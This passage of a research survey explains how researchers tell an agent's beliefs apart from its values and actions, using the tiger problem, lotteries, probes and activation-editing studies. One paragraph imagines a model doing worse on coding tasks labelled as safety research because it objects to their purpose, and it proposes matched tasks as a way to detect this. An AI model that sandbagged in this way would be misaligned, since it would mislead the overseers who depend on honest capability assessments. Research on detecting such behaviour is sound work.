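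where "lead" is how many more growls have come from the other side than from this one. Plotted against the lead, the slope gives β and the height gives c. For example, one agent may overreact to growls (β = 1.70, c = 1) while another updates correctly but gives the penalty too little weight (β = 1, c = 0.30):

| Lead | Overreacting agent stops opening at | Agent that underweights the penalty stops opening at |
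|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 38 |
| 1 | 210 | 210 |
| 2 | 3,972 | 1,185 |

At the usual penalty of 100, both agents listen when there is no lead and open a door when there is any lead, so no amount of ordinary last-step play would tell them apart. Testing them with a penalty of 20 before they hear any growl would distinguish them, because only the second agent would open a door.

A wrong starting belief is harder to detect, because Bayes' rule carries it through every later update. To identify it, the researcher has to assume something about the agent's values, for example that it dislikes a tiger on the left as much as one on the right. An agent whose starting belief favours the left will then treat the two doors differently, whereas underweighting the penalty would affect both doors equally.

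Another experiment first measures the agent's values using a known probability. Without playing any growls, the researcher tells the agent that a door is safe with probability 0.85, then raises the penalty until the agent refuses to open it. Suppose that after a real growl, the agent stops opening the door when the penalty reaches 210. If it stops at 63 with the stated probability, it values the penalty as described and its belief after the growl was about 0.95. If it stops at 210 in both cases, its values explain the choice. As with belief substitution, this works only if the agent adopts the probability it is given.

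A lottery can measure an agent's confidence without any penalty. The agent chooses between winning a prize if the door is safe and winning the same prize with a stated probability q. If it cares only about winning the prize, it should prefer the lottery once q exceeds the probability it assigns to the door being safe, however much it values the prize.

*Premature commitment to uncertain decisions during human NMDA receptor hypofunction* (Salvador, Arnal and colleagues, 2022) used such a lottery to study the drug ketamine. Eighteen people did a version of the card task on ketamine and on a placebo. After each choice, they could be paid by a lottery with stated odds instead of by their accuracy. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that accuracy was similar, at 76% on ketamine and 78% on the placebo. People took the lottery 43% of the time on ketamine and 34% on the placebo, which suggests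 that they were less confident on ketamine even though their choices were about as accurate.

The people whose updating noise increased most on ketamine also became the most willing to give up their own answers. Salvador and colleagues use this to argue against the alternative explanation that ketamine made people like lotteries more. The correlation, across 18 people, supports their explanation without ruling out the other. In the fitted model, the drug's effect on the choices themselves came from updating, where noise rose by 19%. Noise in sensing and choosing was not significant in either condition.

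### An agent may be pursuing something else

Even a correct estimate of beliefs and penalties can mislead if the agent cares about something the researcher left out. *Frugal inference for control* models an agent that wants to reach its target with little effort but is also penalized for each bit of information its belief contains about the hidden state. If that penalty is large, the agent does best by keeping a vague belief and accepting worse control. A researcher who scored only the control would find a belief loss, though the agent had made the best trade-off by its own standard. Everitt and colleagues' models, which took too few measurements before building their towers, may have been saving effort in a similar way.

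To test whether an agent has a different aim, a researcher can keep the evidence and payoffs the same and change something that matters only under that aim, such as how much effort thinking takes or the stated purpose of the task. For example, a researcher could give a model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and the rest as ordinary product work. If the model does worse on the tasks described as safety research, it may object to their stated purpose. A researcher who had tried only those tasks could have mistaken a different aim for a lack of ability.

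## Whether a trained network can be divided into belief, memory and action

The methods so far describe an agent as if it remembered evidence, updated a belief and then chose an action. A programmer can build an agent with a separate part for each job, but a network that learns from reward alone only needs to learn a mapping from histories to actions. In the tiger problem, it could count growls, or learn the best action for each sequence of growls separately, without computing a probability. A researcher could still work out which belief would explain each choice, but the network might not contain any such belief to correct. Sun and colleagues found that training can improve decisions while hardly improving reported beliefs, as we would expect from such a network.

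### Two histories with the same belief

Researchers can partly test from behaviour whether a policy depends only on the correct belief. The probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85 after growls on the left, right and left, and also after growls on the right, left and left. An agent whose actions depend only on the correct belief must behave the same way after both sequences. Suppose that with one step remaining it listens after one sequence and opens the right-hand door after the other. Opening the door has an expected reward 5.5 lower than listening, so the researcher can identify a mistake without measuring any belief. When an agent acts differently after two histories with the same belief, at least one action is a mistake unless the actions are equally good.

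An agent that always opens the door opposite the latest growl would pass this test, because both sequences end with a growl on the left. Comparing right, left, left with left, left, right would detect such an agent.

Passing the test is weak evidence that an agent has a belief. An agent that always listens passes, and so does one that counts growls or gives every growl twice its correct weight. Failing doesn't prove that an agent has no belief, because an agent that gives recent growls too much weight fails even though it may be computing a wrong belief and acting on it consistently.

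Chattopadhayay and Halder turn this equal-belief test into a measurement. They sample the agent's actions after each of the two histories and compare the action frequencies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if they are identical and 0.693 if they don't overlap. They tested GPT-4o in three setups. One received only the latest observation, one kept a belief in its own words, and one received the exact posterior from an external Bayes filter but not the history.

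The tiger problem yielded no pairs of histories to compare. The versions without the filter immediately opened a door in all 40 episodes and found the safe one 80% of the time. The version with the filter listened 1.45 times on average and succeeded 95% of the time. However, in a separate run, it succeeded in only 21 of 25 episodes (84%), so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

A larger task, in which the agent scans and attacks six simulated machines that may be vulnerable, produced 24 pairs:

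| Version of GPT-4o | Median divergence | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 0 | 0 |
| Belief in its own words | 0.043 | 0.693 |
| Exact posterior from a filter | 0 | 0.229 |

For at least a quarter of the pairs, the version that wrote its own belief took entirely different actions after the two histories. The version with the filter received essentially the same prompt for both histories in a pair, and the researchers sampled only five actions per history, so its divergence is probably due to chance. The version with no memory was the most consistent, which shows again that an agent can act consistently without acting well.

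When an external filter computes the belief, the agent is divided into belief and action by construction. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that such an agent depends on the history only through the belief, provided the language model never sees the transcript. The proof doesn't show that the model chooses well. If a network works without an external filter, researchers have to examine its internals to find out whether it can be divided this way.

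### When one machine simulates another

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained small recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks. Each 20-step episode had new hidden probabilities, such as the bias of a coin, which the network had to learn from its observations. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of a Bayes-optimal agent.

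To compare how the agents worked, the researchers treated each one as a machine whose internal state changes with every input. Machine M simulates machine N if there is a map φ from N's states to M's states such that:

- whenever an input moves N from state s to state s′, the same input moves M from φ(s) to φ(s′);
- N in state s and M in state φ(s) give the same output for the same input.

Mikulik and colleagues fitted an approximate map φ between the states of the trained networks and the Bayes-optimal agent in each direction, and measured the errors in states and outputs. The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the networks well, but the networks did not always simulate the Bayes-optimal agent accurately. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep unnecessary distinctions. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads are the same evidence about a coin, so the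 Bayes-optimal agent ends in the same state after either one. If the network ends in a different state after each, no map can send the Bayes-optimal agent's one state to both.

The successful direction is weaker evidence than it may seem. A network could memorise every sequence of growls and separately learn the best action for each. Mapping each sequence to its correct belief satisfies both conditions, so a Bayes-optimal agent simulates this network even though the network never computes a belief. A Bayes-optimal agent also simulates any other agent that remembers its evidence and acts optimally. Simulation in the other direction would be more informative, because it requires the network to have states that correspond to beliefs and change as beliefs do.

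In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks often mapped onto the Bayes-optimal agent's states about as well as the states of trained networks did. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights tends to reach a different state after each history. The state therefore retains the history in scrambled form, and a flexible map can recover the belief from it. A researcher who finds beliefs in a trained network should repeat the analysis on an untrained copy.

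Training a network on reward alone does not push it to merge histories that imply the same belief. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) proposes also training the network to predict future observations, so that its states more closely resemble correct beliefs.

### What recurrent networks keep and discard

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tracked how such representations developed during training. Their networks learned to estimate the value of each action in several tasks, including a T-shaped maze with a cue at the start. The researchers estimated the mutual information between the network's state and the correct belief, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

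Mutual information rose during training, and networks with more of it generally earned more reward. In a maze with a corridor 50 steps long, no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. The best networks had about 6.5 bits, close to the limit of 6.67.

But bits don't measure how much a fact matters. The limit comes from 102 possible states (51 positions × 2 cues). The position alone provides log₂ 51 = 5.67 bits, and the cue adds only 1. A network that had forgotten the cue could therefore exceed 5 bits and still have to guess which way to turn.

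Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. As training went on, the networks' states contained more information about beliefs that mattered and less about the irrelevant variables. This resembles the value-directed approximation that Poupart and Boutilier proposed.

As with probes, a network that only stored the history could also score highly, so these results can't distinguish remembered evidence from an updated belief. They are also correlational, so they don't show that the network uses either one.

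### What low regret requires an agent to remember

POMDP theory proves that a belief is enough for optimal action, but it doesn't prove that a successful agent must have one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a partial converse for agents that bet on future observations. Each bet specifies some actions and an event, such as "if you listen again, the growl will come from the left", and the agent answers yes or no. Regret here is the fraction by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible rate.

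After a single growl on the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, and the next growl will come from the left with probability 0.745. After the sequence right, right, left, these probabilities are 0.15 and 0.255. An agent that remembers only the latest growl can't tell the two histories apart, so it must bet the same way after both. If it always bets on the left, it is correct 74.5% of the time after the single growl but only 25.5% of the time after the sequence, when the best bet would be correct 74.5% of the time. Its regret is zero after the single growl and 1 − 0.255/0.745 = 0.66 after the sequence, an average of 0.33. Betting on the right, or at random, gives the same average.

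The general theorem concerns pairs of histories that end with the same observation. Suppose an event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other, but the agent's memory is the same after both. If this is true for a share q of the pairs and bets in an evaluation, then

average regret ≥ q × 2γ ÷ (1 + 2γ)

With γ = 0.245 and q = 1, the limit is 0.33, as in the example. With q = 0.01, it is only 0.0033. An agent with regret below the limit must distinguish between some of these histories. The theorem allows for random choices and doesn't assume that the agent is optimal.

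It assumes that the evaluation includes such bets, that enough of them have clear answers, and that betting doesn't affect the world. It doesn't apply to distinctions that the evaluation doesn't test. For example, in the last step of the ordinary tiger problem, listening is best after both of the histories above, so an agent can merge them without doing worse.

Even very low regret doesn't give the researcher a unique belief to read out of the network. Agents that believe 0.85 and 0.99 place the same yes-or-no bet, and Nayebi proves that perfect answers to every bet of this kind can still leave the probabilities undetermined. Asking the agent to choose between the event and lotteries with known odds does recover them approximately. With K evenly spaced lotteries,

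average squared error ≤ 2 × average regret + 1 ÷ (4K²)

For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, this limit is 0.0225. It allows a typical error of 0.15, which is enough to confuse 0.85 with 0.99.

The recovered probabilities are revealed beliefs about future observations, but they don't show where or how the network represents those beliefs. The theorem on memory only rules out merging histories, so an agent that keeps the full transcript satisfies it. Nayebi shows that two agents' memories must match, up to relabelling, if both have vanishing regret and neither keeps unnecessary distinctions, but Mikulik and colleagues' networks probably did keep some unnecessary distinctions.

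### From finding a belief to changing it

Linear probes can often recover beliefs from networks that learn to predict sequences. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that a probe of a small transformer trained on two interacting processes explained at least 99.2% of the variation in the correct beliefs about each process. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a control in which a network's activations encoded the belief poorly but still revealed the current hidden state more often than chance. Identifying the most likely state from a network's activations therefore doesn't show that the network represents the whole belief.

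To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change that information. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families long sequences of letters generated by processes with hidden states. Probes explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the correct beliefs about the hidden states. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different belief, the models' predictions moved towards the ones that belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

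However, a belief about the hidden state also determines the probabilities of the next letter, so the edit may have worked by changing a stored prediction. That would be like changing an agent's forecast of the next growl without changing where it thinks the tiger is. Balcells and colleagues found that edits designed to leave the next-letter probabilities unchanged still affected later layers, but they did not establish whether such edits change predictions of letters further ahead. The task also had no payoffs, so the experiment tests prediction rather than action.

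### Editing beliefs about a traveller

The experiment closest to a test of belief and action is in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026). It studied models that recommend flights over five rounds. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The hidden state is how much the user likes or dislikes a late departure, a long flight, more stops and a higher price.

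The researchers compared two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, one trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant's recommendations and one trained on the users' true choices. To edit a belief, they averaged the model's activations over the 500 training examples with the strongest belief about one feature, such as a preference for expensive flights. They mixed this average into the activations in layers 18 to 25, starting where the user gave feedback in round four and continuing for the next 32 positions.

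The researchers averaged the model's accuracy on edits that should change the Bayesian recommendation with its accuracy on edits that should not, so a model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5.

| Measurement | Trained on Bayesian recommendations | Trained on users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that match the Bayesian assistant's | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Matches if the assistant's rule acts on the decoded belief | 0.86 | 0.78 |
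| Balanced accuracy after an edit | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Balanced accuracy with the other model's activations | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The score of 0.77 is good evidence that the edited activations influence the Bayes-trained model's recommendations in roughly the way a belief should. Random edits of the same size changed almost nothing. When the model failed to give the new recommendation, it usually kept its old one rather than switching to the wrong flight.

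The second row splits the shortfall much as belief loss and action loss do, but measures matching recommendations rather than reward. The Bayes-trained model falls 0.16 short of full agreement. Applying the Bayesian assistant's rule to the model's decoded beliefs recovers 0.02, leaving 0.14 attributable to the beliefs. For the model trained on users' choices, the rule recovers 0.09 and leaves 0.22. As with other decoded beliefs, the probe may have missed information or corrected the model's consistent errors, because it was trained on that assistant's beliefs.

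Tsvilodub and colleagues take the 0.52 to suggest that the model trained on users' choices doesn't use its encoded beliefs. But this model matched the Bayesian recommendation 69% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, which it could hardly do without using some information about the user's preferences. The researchers chose the layers and positions for the edit to suit the Bayes-trained model, so the edit may have missed the information that the other model uses, and its failure is weaker evidence than a success would be.

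The timing of an edit matters for the same reason. In the upper layers, probes could still decode the Bayes-trained model's belief, but editing it there had no effect. The model may nonetheless have used the belief, since it may already have reached later positions from lower layers.

### A belief without a single location

Editing one position in one layer also had no effect. In preliminary tests on flight duration, full-strength edits to a single layer over 32 positions scored 0.75, while edits to eight layers over four positions scored 0.63. The relevant information was therefore spread over many positions in the text.

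To find out how the Bayes-trained model combines evidence, the researchers blocked some of the connections between positions. When the model could gather evidence from all earlier rounds only at the final recommendation, its agreement with the assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.68. When each round could draw only on the feedback from the round before, as in a Bayes filter that passes its belief forward, agreement fell to 0.56. The model had not been trained under either restriction, but the larger drop under the second suggests that it relies more on rereading the evidence than on a running belief.

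The averaged activations contain whatever the 500 examples have in common. That could include both a record that the user chose expensive flights and the conclusion that the user likes them, so the edit may have replaced remembered evidence, a belief, or both.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also ran a version of the equal-belief test by shuffling the first four rounds. Average accuracy hardly changed for either fine-tuned model. But changes in individual recommendations could have cancelled out in the average, so comparing each conversation with its shuffled copy would be a stricter test.

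The causal result doesn't hold for every network. The edits had some effect in Llama 3.1 8B but almost none in Qwen 2.5 7B, even though Bayesian training improved the recommendations of both. Similar gains in behaviour may therefore depend on different internal mechanisms.

### Which claims about a belief error are causal

Suppose an agent opens a door after one growl, and a researcher blames a belief of 0.95. That could mean several different things:

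| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts as if it believed 0.95 | Its choices as the payoffs vary | A description of its behaviour |
| The agent's belief loss is 5.5 | The best action for its stated or decoded belief | A calculation of what acting on that belief would cost |
| The agent would listen if it knew the correct probability | It listens when the prompt gives 0.85 | A causal effect of the information in the prompt |
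| The agent opened the door because it represents 0.95 internally | It listens after an edit that changes the representation to 0.85 | A causal effect of the edited activations |

Only the edit tests for a belief error inside the network, but the other claims can still be useful. An as-if belief can predict what the agent will do at other penalties, even if the network contains nothing like a probability. A developer deciding whether to add a Bayes filter only needs to know whether the agent does better with the correct probability in its prompt.

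Even a successful edit may change something other than a belief, such as the agent's general reluctance to open doors. The researcher can rule this out by testing the edit on several decisions. Lowering the belief from 0.95 to 0.85 should lower the penalty at which the agent stops opening the door from 210 to about 63. If the agent can bet on the door or take a lottery for the same prize, the edit should also lower the winning probability at which it switches to the lottery from 0.95 to 0.85. Greater reluctance to open doors could explain the first change but not the second.

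If the same edit passed both tests after many different histories, it would be reasonable to treat belief and action as separate parts of that network. Tsvilodub and colleagues' edits worked across different sets of flights, but every decision was about which flight to recommend. The edits therefore don't show that the same representation would guide a different kind of decision.
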